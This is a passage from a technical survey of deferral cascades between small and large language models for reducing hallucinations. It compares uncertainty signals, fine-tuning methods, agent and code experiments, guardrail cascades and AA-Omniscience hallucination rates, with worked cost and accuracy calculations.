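A scorer trained on the first model's internal activations might better predict which errors the target will correct. In a related experiment on synthetic arithmetic, Pishehvar and colleagues raised the AUROC for this prediction from 0.733 to 0.895. But the test set had only 26 problems, and they had tried several versions of the scorer. At a deferral rate of 30%, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, or one more correct answer.

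### When even a perfect signal gains little

The oracle headroom is the most accuracy a perfect signal could add over always calling the large model, and it equals the share of questions that only the first model gets right. It was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 points, or two problems out of 96, on synthetic arithmetic.

On PopQA, the headroom was zero in a small preliminary sample. The first accuracy measurements were too low because the program graded only the last sentence of each response, which often left out the answer. Grading the full response raised the 12B model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the 1B model's from 4% to 12%. Both models still failed on 72% of the questions, and the 1B model answered none correctly that the 12B model missed. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that both models lacked the facts and that such questions call for retrieval, so they did not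 test semantic entropy on PopQA.

Deferral could still have reduced the share of questions left without a right answer from 88% to 72%, but no signal could have done better than sending every question to the larger model. The result also depends on the target model, since a larger one may correctly answer questions that neither Gemma model can. In the experiment by Chen, Chen and Yen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 65.9% of PopQA questions right, though under a different grading method.

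Models from 2026 can also leave little room for routing to improve accuracy. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) tested two newer models, Astra and Gemini, on 40 biology questions. Each got 30 right, and at least one was right on 33, the most a router could get by choosing between them. The best routers also got 30 right, short of the 32 that the researchers required before starting a larger test.

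The main experiment used cheaper models and 144 new questions. Haiku 5.5 answered first, and a trained policy used its answer to decide whether to call another model. The baseline was a random mixture of 95% Haiku and 5% GPT-5.6 Luna. The policy got 87 questions right, a gain of 1.35 percentage points over the mixture, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 3.47. A policy that used only the question got 86 right.

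Deferring every question that Haiku failed to answer did better, with 92 right answers, but it cost $0.710 per 1,000 questions, over the budget of $0.678. Deferring only enough of these questions, picked at random, to match the trained policy's cost would have given about 86 right answers. The trained policy therefore beat this much simpler rule by less than one right answer. Tariq and Guinan measured accuracy, but a rule that defers only non-answers cannot remove any of Haiku's false answers.

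### The cost of sampling

In units of one first-model answer, a target-model answer must cost γ > k/(1 − r) for a cascade with k samples and a deferral rate of r to be cheaper than the target model alone. Solving for r gives the highest deferral rate at which the cascade still saves money:

r < 1 − k/γ

The large Gemma model has about 12 times as many parameters as the small one, and Pishehvar and colleagues use this ratio as a rough estimate of γ, the ratio of the models' costs. With ten samples, the cascade saves money only if it defers fewer than 17% of the questions. At about that rate, it answered 42.4% of questions correctly, fewer than the large model alone. At the best deferral rate, 56%, the cascade cost 16.7 units, 39% more than always calling the large model. To break even at that rate, the large model would have to cost 23 times as much as the small one.

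Using fewer samples solved this problem. The table gives results from a separate run on the same 250 questions. In that run, the target model alone got 48.4% right at a cost of 12 units.

| Samples | Deferral must stay below | AUROC for first model's errors | Deferral rate tested | Right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.791 | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.865 | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
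| 10 | 17% | 0.862 | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |

The accuracy with three samples comes from combining semantic entropy with token probabilities, while the other rows use semantic entropy alone. Error detection was as good with five samples as with ten. Combining the two signals with five samples gave 50.8% accuracy at a cost of 9.8 units, a higher accuracy and a lower cost than the target model alone.

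The lookup method needs no samples and would use only 6.8 units per question at a deferral rate of 56%. Preparing its 150 reference questions uses another 3,300 units, so it takes about 635 questions before the method uses fewer units in total than always calling the target. But its signal is much weaker, and these figures do not show whether the cascade would be accurate enough.

Repeated sampling is even harder to justify when the two models have similar prices. In Tariq and Guinan's first test, GPT-5.6 Luna cost only 1.26 times as much per question as Haiku 5.5. A cascade that sampled Haiku once per question would be cheaper than using GPT-5.6 Luna alone only if it deferred fewer than 21% of questions, and one that sampled Haiku twice would always cost more.

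### Confident and consistent errors

Token probabilities and repeated sampling both fail to flag an error when the model is confidently wrong. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested this by pairing first models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters with target models of up to 4 billion. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the average entropy of the token probabilities was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, so a threshold on it could not separate them.

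Semantic entropy often still varied. On one multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the system deferred the question to Qwen2.5 3B, which correctly answered B. Of the seven methods Mudgal compared, deferral by semantic entropy was the most accurate in 13 of the 35 combinations, while the unmodified first model was the most accurate in 11.

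These two findings are hard to reconcile. Mudgal reports that the answers were often two to five tokens long and that each token had a probability above 0.999. Five samples from such a distribution would be identical at least 97% of the time, so four different letters in five samples should be extremely rare. The token entropies probably do not describe the distribution the samples came from. Pishehvar and colleagues also found a weak but useful signal in the token probabilities of a 1-billion-parameter model, so the claim that these probabilities are uninformative in small models needs another test.

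Deferring from SmolLM2 360M to the larger SmolLM2 1.7B raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 3 points, while deferring to Phi-3.5-mini, a stronger model from another developer, raised it by 26. Mudgal did not compare these gains with those from random deferral or from using the target model alone. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, the cascade with Phi-3.5-mini deferred 80% of the questions, so most of its 45-point gain could have come from using the stronger model so often.

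The samples were also small, with 20 to 50 questions per combination. With 20 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 5 points. SmolLM2 360M alone scored 70% on WinoGrande in one comparison and 40% in another. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing should give about 50%, yet Llama 3.2 1B scored 0%. The grading program probably failed to recognise many answers. If so, some of the gains elsewhere may come from target models that follow the answer format better.

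Gemma 3 1B gave the clearest example of consistent errors. It repeated the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was close to zero on every benchmark and the system rarely had a reason to defer. Accuracy did not improve on any of the five benchmarks and fell by 3 points on average. On GSM8K, however, semantic entropy detected the same model's errors well, probably because worked solutions can diverge at many points, while one-letter answers can differ only in the letter.

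### Training the first model to signal its errors

Designers can also train the first model to give a better signal. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a set of training questions, then added a new "confident" token to each right answer and a different new token to each wrong one. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but did not train it to produce the text of the wrong answers. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. The method, called Self-REF, needs one extra token per answer instead of several full samples.

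The table gives the share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to defer to Llama 3 70B for the cascade to be about as accurate as the larger model alone.

| Signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Answer probability, fine-tuned model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Answer probability, original model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

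Fine-tuning also teaches the small model about the task. The 70B model had no such training, which makes it easier to match. The second row largely controls for this advantage. The remaining difference is large on MMLU and MedQA but only 5 points on GSM8K.

Better calibration did not guarantee better deferral. On MMLU, the confidence tokens needed less than half as many deferrals as the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities, despite being worse calibrated on cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The confidence tokens scored 11.5 and the answer probabilities 0.6, where lower is better.

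Confidence tokens still worked on new kinds of questions, but less well. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, it had to defer about 70% of the questions to match the larger 70B model, compared with 39% after training on MMLU. They describe the loss as slight, which better fits their other small model, Mistral 7B, whose rate rose only from 70% to 75%. Confident errors also remained, especially in technical subjects and law. In one example, the small model chose the wrong number of clock cycles for a calculation and marked its answer as confident, so the system kept that answer instead of deferring to the 70B model, which would have been right.

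Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, instead change what the small model minimises during fine-tuning. Their training loss, Gatekeeper, has two parts:

loss = α × L(right) + (1 − α) × L(wrong)

L(right) is low when the model gives high probability to its correct answers. L(wrong) is low when the model spreads its probability evenly over all options on questions it gets wrong. A smaller α puts more weight on making the model unsure when it is wrong. After training, the system uses an ordinary confidence threshold to choose which questions to defer.

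Rabanser and colleagues score deferral by comparing the cascade's accuracy at each deferral rate with that of random and ideal deferral. On the easy and challenge versions of the ARC science questions, Gatekeeper improved this score by factors of 7 and 10 over the same model without the extra training. We cannot tell from these factors how many wrong answers were removed, because a tenfold improvement on a score near zero can still be small. Lower values of α also made the small model less accurate. A cascade with a less accurate small model can beat random deferral by a wider margin and still give more wrong answers.

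Another weakness of Gatekeeper is that it compares free-text answers with the reference token by token, so it can train a model to assign low confidence to a correct answer that uses different words. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested only one language-model family.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because the question has no single answer. A stronger model may supply the missing fact, but it cannot make an ambiguous question clear. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the two causes by dividing the first model's expected loss into an irreducible part I, which even a perfect target would suffer, and a reducible part R, which deferral would remove. With a charge α for deferring and a penalty β for abstaining, the expected costs are:

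- accepting the first model's answer: I + R
- deferring: I + α
- abstaining: β

The system takes the option with the lowest loss. Suppose α is 0.1 and β, the loss from abstaining, is 0.5. For a clear question about an obscure fact, with I = 0.05 and R = 0.40, the loss is 0.15 for deferring and 0.45 for accepting, so the system defers. For an ambiguous question, with I = 0.60 and R = 0.05, the loss is 0.70 for deferring and 0.65 for accepting, so the system abstains. A threshold on total uncertainty would defer the ambiguous question first because its total is higher.

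To estimate I and R, Peale and colleagues need several independent labels for each calibration example. They group examples by the first model's prediction and confidence. Disagreement among people who labelled the same example indicates ambiguity, and the rest of the model's loss counts as reducible. Once the system has stored these groups, a designer can change α, β or the measure of loss without retraining.

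On synthetic data, this method had a lower loss than deferral by total uncertainty at the same deferral rate. On three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs, it gave little benefit once the first model was calibrated, because examples with high irreducible loss also tended to have high total loss. Some uncalibrated models improved, but Peale and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the calibration. On the sentence pairs, allowing all three actions still gave a lower total cost than allowing only two.

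The experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and the target was the distribution of human labels, so the target never lacked knowledge. A real target model can also lack the fact, as both Gemma models did on most PopQA questions. Deferring to it would then not reduce the first model's uncertainty, even though that uncertainty would be reducible in principle.

### Tests against hallucination itself

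Most of these studies test a signal against right and wrong answers. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty signals against hallucination labels. They used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, all old by 2026 standards. The four tasks included short factual questions, requests about things that do not exist, and answers based on a supplied text. They measured how well the signals detected hallucinations and did not defer any questions.

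Most signals were moderately good or good at separating false answers from right ones on short factual questions, with abstentions excluded. For answers based on a supplied text, where a hallucination is a claim that the text does not support, most were close to chance. The best signals also changed from task to task. For a given model, the rankings of signals on two tasks had an average agreement of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Rankings agreed better between models on the same task, at 0.66 for short factual questions. Success on short factual questions is therefore little reason to expect a signal to work on summaries.

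Agnimo and colleagues also tested the number of tokens in the response as a control, which needs no extra computation. For Llama 2 13B on the tasks with a supplied text, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty signal. Longer responses contain more claims that can be unsupported, and the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, the token count was barely better than chance. Within each length group, the probability of the whole response remained informative for Mistral 7B but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

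## Experiments on long answers, structured data and agents

A short factual answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a long one can contain a single false claim among many true ones. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. Then 64% of such answers contain at least one false claim, and even a system that identified them perfectly would have to defer them all, although only 5% of all claims are false. For each deferred answer, the target model would rewrite all 20 claims to correct one or two, and it could add errors of its own.

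### Token probabilities and length

Token probabilities are also hard to combine into one score when answers differ in length. Suppose a first model gives a short answer of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and a long answer of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.98. In the last row of the table, the probability of one token in the long answer, perhaps an invented date, is changed to 0.30.

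| Answer | Product of probabilities | Typical probability (average of logarithms) | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Long, no doubtful token | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Long, one doubtful token | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

A cascade that uses the product defers both long answers before the short one, even though only one of them contains a doubtful date. With the average, it defers the short answer first. With the lowest probability, it defers the long answer with the doubtful date first, then the short answer, then the other long answer.

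*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found both biases in cascades of Google's early FLAN-T5 models. In French-to-English translation, deferral based on the summed log-probability mostly selected long outputs, while deferral based on the average mostly selected short ones. Length was still informative, because the longest translations often repeated the same phrase over and over.

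To address this, they sorted an answer's token probabilities and took the value at a chosen position, or quantile, with quantile 0 being the lowest probability. No single quantile worked well on every dataset, so they trained a small network on several quantiles as well as the sum and the average. For tasks graded by accuracy, the network learned to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong.

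On TriviaQA, accuracy averaged over all deferral rates was about 8.4% with random deferral, 7.3% with the summed log-probability (13% worse in relative terms) and 9.7% with the trained network (15% better). The average log-probability did 4% better than random deferral. The absolute differences are small because the models were weak. The lowest probability in the answer did as badly as the sum, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to include an unlikely word. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy and translation quality, but not false claims.

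Later work has not settled on one way of combining the probabilities. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared six and found the 0.4 quantile comparable to its usual rule. *UCCI* (2026) converts the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up into an estimated probability of error, using answers already marked right or wrong. On its own workload, these estimates differed from the observed error rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In *Training-Free Semantic Deferrals for Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith report that agreement in meaning between several models' outputs is a better signal than token probabilities on a set of tasks that includes translation and summarisation. In their other experiments, it did not beat token probabilities on TriviaQA.

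All of these methods accept or replace the whole answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes splitting the answer into claims and comparing each one with the available evidence. The system repairs unsupported claims where it can trace their origin, and sends claims it can't decide to retrieval, a clarifying question, abstention or escalation. According to the paper, a cautious system can look reliable by escalating almost everything, so an evaluation must also count the escalated claims and how many of them the system repaired. Systems can also defer individual tokens to a specialised model.

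### Stated values and abstentions in a product catalogue

Structured data avoids the problem of mixed claims, because each field holds one value that is right or wrong. Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, studied a cascade at Amazon that fills in product attributes, such as size or material, from product descriptions. The model must state a value or abstain, and abstaining can be correct because an attribute may not apply to the product or may be missing from its description.

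The first model was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, and the deferral target was the much larger Qwen3-235B, without that fine-tuning. The deferral signal was the average log-probability of the output tokens. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.743 when the first model stated a value and 0.715 when it abstained.

That gap is modest, but a single threshold had other drawbacks. The first model's abstentions were right 88% of the time and the target model's only 39% of the time, so deferring an abstention usually made little sense. Among stated values, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 for free text to 0.86 for numbers. Score ranges also differed by value type, so a common threshold of −0.05 would defer about 14% of the yes-or-no values and 48% of the text values.

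Mansoori and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on the type of output d (value or abstention) and the family of attribute a (such as numeric or text):

accept the first model's output if average log-probability > τ(d, a), otherwise defer

The version they recommend keeps every abstention and sets a separate threshold for the values in each family. They tested the policies on about 408,000 human-labelled examples and reported precision and recall. These figures imply that about 82% of the examples had a value to state, which gives the shares in the table.

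| System | Right value | False value | Abstained | Deferred | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 74.3% | 19.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Target model alone | 55.8% | 18.1% | 26.1% | 100% | 19.8 |
| One threshold for all outputs | 69.8% | 16.1% | 14.0% | 28.4% | 6.3 |
| Separate thresholds for values and abstentions | 69.7% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 6.0 |
| Threshold for each family, abstentions kept | 71.0% | 16.2% | 12.8% | 19.3% | 4.6 |

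The recommended policy lowered the overall hallucination rate from 19.6% to 16.2%, below that of either model alone. Deferring 19.3% of the examples at random would have lowered the rate only to about 19.3%, because the target model produces nearly as many false values as the first model. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from the signal, unlike in the PopQA experiment by Chen, Chen and Yen.

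But the cascade did not improve accuracy, which went from 79.7% to 79.3% when correct abstentions were counted as right. It stated 3.4 percentage points fewer false values, but also 3.3 points fewer right ones, because the target model often abstained where the first model had stated a value. The cascade worked mainly by making the system more cautious, a benefit that accuracy alone would not show.

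Compared with a single threshold, separating values from abstentions alone lowered the deferral rate by only 2 points and the share of false values by less than half a point. Setting a threshold for each family lowered the deferral rate by another 7 points but raised the share of false values by half a point.

### Uncertain steps in an agent's task

In an agent's task, one bad action can cause later actions to go wrong. Switchcraft (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) is a small classifier that chooses a model before each action, picking the cheapest one expected to make the tool call correctly. A deferral system instead waits until the first model has proposed an action before deciding whether to use another model.

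In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then picks an action. If the uncertainty of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons about the step from scratch, and the agent takes the large model's action without further checks. The small model resumes at the next step.

To choose the signal, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps taken by the small model as useful or not. Three scores based on the action's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for detecting steps that were not useful. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the written reasoning. Semantic entropy reached 0.67 on the actions but required repeated sampling. The researchers then used 100 practice episodes to set the threshold so that the agent would call the large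 model about five times per episode.

The agent ran in two text environments with a limit of 50 steps. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. In MiniGrid, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-80B as the first model and the average log-probability of the action's tokens as the signal. The last column gives the cascade's calls to the target model as a share of the calls the target needed when working alone.

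| Environment and target model | First model alone | Random deferral | Deferral by uncertainty | Target model alone | Calls to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 15% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 11% |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 18% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% | 16% |

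The cascade roughly matched the target model in three of the four rows, with few calls to it. With Qwen3-480B as the target, the 400 ALFWorld episodes cost $15.39, against $52.44 for the target alone. But random deferral achieved between half and four fifths of the cascade's improvement over the first model. The gap of 2 to 4 points between random deferral and the cascade is close to the margin of error in any single row, although random deferral scored lower in all four.

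Random deferral may work well here because many of the small model's bad steps are repetitions, such as returning to a room it has already searched. A single action from a better model can break such a loop, and its exact timing matters less. On a factual question, by contrast, the target model helps only if the system defers that question.

Uncertainty also tends to rise after an agent has made a mistake. In ALFWorld, calls to the large model came mostly late in an episode, when the small model was already far off course. Uncertainty is therefore more useful for rescuing a failing attempt than for preventing the first mistake. The success rates are only indirect evidence about hallucination, because they measure completed tasks and an agent can fail without stating anything false.

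### Stopping partway through an answer

A cascade normally pays for the first model's whole answer before deciding whether to keep it. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, has the first model stop as soon as it seems likely to fail. At each step t of a generation with T steps, the system estimates B, the probability that the finished answer would be right. Let q be the target model's chance of being right, γ the cost of calling it, L the cost of a wrong answer and κ the cost of each further step by the first model. The expected costs are then:

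- handing over now: γ + (1 − q)L
- finishing the answer: (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L

Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last step, this rule is the optimal deferral rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues for a target model that is equally reliable on every question. With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and T = 40, the system defers at the first step if B is below 0.828 and at the last step if B is below 0.75.

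This rule hands over too early because it compares handing over now only with never handing over. Waiting one more step has little downside and provides more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, where the first model is right 60% of the time, the rule handed over 62% of questions after a single token. The best schedule, which Shaikh computed by working backwards from the last step, kept the threshold below 0.1 until the end and then raised it to 0.75.

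Shaikh also tested early stopping on 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the first model and the 7B version as the target. A simple trained scorer estimated B from running averages of three token-level signals. The test used one constant threshold, so it did not evaluate the optimal schedule.

| System | Tasks solved | Deferred | Tokens generated, relative to first model alone |
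|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.3% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Deferral during the answer | 74.7% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Deferral after the answer | 75.0% | not given | 1.41 |
| Target model alone | 80.9% | 100% | not given |

Deferring 37% of the tasks at random would have solved about 69% of them all, so the signal accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The system handed tasks over after 29% of the generation on average, which saved enough tokens to offset the ones the target model wrote. However, the token count weights both models' tokens equally, and a token from the 7B model takes almost five times as much computation. The cascade would therefore cost more money and use more energy than the first model alone, and its relative advantage over waiting for the full answer would probably shrink.

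Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence. The AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. For part of the answer, the token-level signals hardly separated successes from failures, because some wrong programs looked confident and some correct ones did not. Simulated errors of this kind were much more harmful. When 30% of the failures produced the signals of a success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions the system deferred fell from 47% to 37%.

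The target model solved 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the first model failed, compared with 80.9% of all tasks. No deferral rule could therefore have solved more than 83.3% of the tasks. Unit tests decided which programs were correct, so these results concern failed code rather than false statements.

### Deferring the check

A system can also keep the first model's answer and have another model judge whether it is sound. This suits long text with a source document, where the checker looks for faithfulness errors, such as claims that the document does not support. *FaithLens* (2025) describes two approaches: prompting a large general model such as GPT-4o, or training a specialised checker that is cheaper to run. A cascade can use the specialised checker on every answer and the general model only when the checker has low confidence.

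*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested this design with guardrails, models that screen text for problems. It names unfaithful content among the reasons for using guardrails, but its ten benchmarks all concern harmful content. The 18 guardrails' confidence differed from their accuracy by 6 to 28 percentage points on average, and standard corrections reduced this gap to below 2.5 points for most of them. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guardrail to an 8-billion-parameter one then came within one point of the larger one's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, the cascade would have deferred about a fifth of the inputs.

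Other work on harmful content supports this. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) chooses between a small and a large guardrail for each input, because the small one does worse mainly on hard examples. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guardrail to be better calibrated. With thresholds meant to let the guardrail decide at least 80% of cases alone, it decided about three quarters of the test cases with this training and only about two fifths without it. The guardrail without this training could still look very accurate, because it decided only the easy cases.

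It is uncertain whether these savings carry over to hallucination. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, deferral between checkers helped with three types of hallucination and hurt with another. Checking faithfulness also requires comparing each claim with a document, whereas a harmful request is often recognisable from its wording.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), software that directs requests to models, first uses a small classifier to decide whether a request calls for facts. It skips fact-checking for the 40% to 60% of requests that don't, such as creative writing. For the rest, a detector marks unsupported words in the answer, and the system separates claims that contradict the source from claims the source does not mention. Marking the words would let a system send one doubtful claim to another model instead of the whole answer.

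### When the target model sees the draft

A system that defers a long answer can either show the target model the first model's draft or withhold it. The draft may contain correct details that the target would miss, and revising it can take less work than starting again. But it also contains the errors that triggered the deferral.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed individual claims along chains of two or three models. Each model received the prompt and all earlier answers and wrote a new answer. Every model ran on every prompt, so these cascades did not involve deferral. The prompts covered ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The researchers matched each claim to the closest one in the next answer and classified what happened to it.

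| Fate of the claim | First to second model | Second to third model |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False claim made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Over a chain of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. The score combines similarity to reference facts with a language model's judgement, so 0.272 does not mean that 27% of claims were false. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to deletions and to corrections of claims that were already true. False claims stayed the same or became worse in a third of cases at the first handover and in almost a quarter at the second.

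Revision does not explain all of the fall in the score. Each model's average matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama might have scored about as well without earlier drafts to revise, but the study did not test it alone.

A separate test that varied the order in which the models wrote gives a better comparison. GPT-5.3's hallucination score was 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it wrote last, after drafts by the other two models, with almost the same factual accuracy (about 79%). The drafts seem to have helped it. When a single model revised its own answer, the score was 0.37, so a second attempt may explain part of the gain. But GPT-5.3 received drafts from models with lower hallucination scores than its own, whereas in deferral a stronger model receives a draft from a weaker one, and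 only when that draft is probably wrong.

In a cascade, showing the target model the first model's draft could reduce both rescues and harms. A target model that relies on the draft will repeat some errors it would not have made alone, which raises the correlation between the two models' errors. It may also keep right answers that it would otherwise have replaced with wrong ones, like the six that deferral lost in the GSM8K test by Pishehvar and colleagues. If the deferral signal is useful, most deferred drafts should contain errors, so the lost rescues are likely to matter more than the avoided harms on short questions. In a long answer with one false claim among 20, keeping the 19 correct claims could matter more.

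The experiments with agents and programs do not settle whether the target model should see the first model's work. Shaikh's design passes the partial reasoning, tool results and retrieved evidence to the target model as text, but in the test the target started each task from scratch, as it does in *ReDAct*. A cautious design would pass on the tool results and documents, which the target model can check for itself, and leave out the first model's conclusions.

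## Benchmark comparisons: do stronger models hallucinate less?

Designers usually choose a target model because it is larger or scores higher on general tests, and they assume it will also give fewer false answers. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, can test this assumption because it counts abstentions separately from false answers.

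### The AA-Omniscience test

Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The system rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. For example, when a question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, the system specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also tried the questions on models from many leading developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

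The models answer from memory, without documents or search tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each answer one of the benchmark's four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models.

The questions were chosen to be hard, so models give more false answers on them than they would in ordinary use. The questions a small model defers in a cascade are also harder than average, but many of them are easy for a strong model, so the benchmark is a harder test of a target model than most cascades would be.

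### Capability and hallucination in 2025

In the first AA-Omniscience results, general capability did not reliably predict low hallucination. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability but did badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general scores, did better than both. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

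In the article that introduced the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues report that large models such as Kimi K2 Thinking tended to be more accurate than smaller ones. But Llama 3.1 405B had a better balance of correct and incorrect answers than the larger Kimi K2 models, because its conditional hallucination rate was only 51%.

### Deferring from Claude 4.5 Haiku to GPT-5

Deferring to a more accurate model can increase the number of false answers, as two models from those results show. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and the lowest conditional rate, 26%. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%. Both models' developers have since released several newer generations.

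Suppose that a cascade keeps every answer that Haiku got right or wrong and sends all other questions to GPT-5. The smallest possible share of false answers follows in four steps:

1. Haiku did not get 84% of the questions right. It answered 26% of these falsely, which is 21.8% of all questions. The remaining 62.2% go to GPT-5.
2. GPT-5 did not get 61% of the questions right. It answered 81% of these falsely, which is 49.4% of all questions.
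3. The cascade keeps Haiku's answers on 16 + 21.8 = 37.8% of the questions. Even if GPT-5 was wrong on every one of these, it must also have been wrong on deferred questions that make up 49.4 − 37.8 = 11.6% of the total.
4. The cascade therefore gives false answers to at least 21.8 + 11.6 = 33.4% of all questions.

This minimum requires GPT-5 to be wrong on every question that Haiku got right, which is very unlikely. The table also gives two estimates that are more realistic. The first assumes that GPT-5 does as well on the deferred questions as on the whole benchmark. The second assumes that GPT-5 gets right every question that Haiku got right, and that it does as well on the deferred questions as on those Haiku got wrong.

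| System | Right | False | Partial or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 16.0% | 21.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 39.0% | 49.4% | 11.6% |
| Cascade, fewest possible false answers | 55.0% | 33.4% | 11.6% |
| Cascade, GPT-5 does as well as on all questions | 40.2% | 52.6% | 7.2% |
| Cascade, GPT-5 right wherever Haiku is | 33.0% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The number of right answers also at least doubles in every case, but in both realistic estimates the cascade gives more false answers than either model alone.

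The calculation counts Haiku's partially correct answers as deferred, although a real system could not identify them as incomplete. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, which must be Haiku's because every other model's conditional rate was too high for it to have attempted so few. About 4% of Haiku's answers were therefore partially correct, and keeping them would lower the minimum from 33.4% to about 29%.

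False answers could only increase here, because the cascade deferred only questions that Haiku had not answered falsely. With a perfect uncertainty signal, the system would also defer all of Haiku's wrong answers and keep only its correct ones, which covered 16% of questions. But GPT-5 would then give false answers to at least 49.4 − 16 = 33.4% of all questions, the same minimum as before. It would be safer to defer Haiku's doubtful answers and keep its abstentions, as Mansoori and colleagues recommend for the product catalogue.

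### Newer models on the original benchmark

Newer models answer many more questions correctly, which lowers their overall hallucination rate even if they guess almost as readily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the original benchmark's questions right and had a conditional rate of 72.6%. Its overall rate was therefore 23.8%, less than half of GPT-5's 49.4%, although its conditional rate was only about 8 points lower than GPT-5's.

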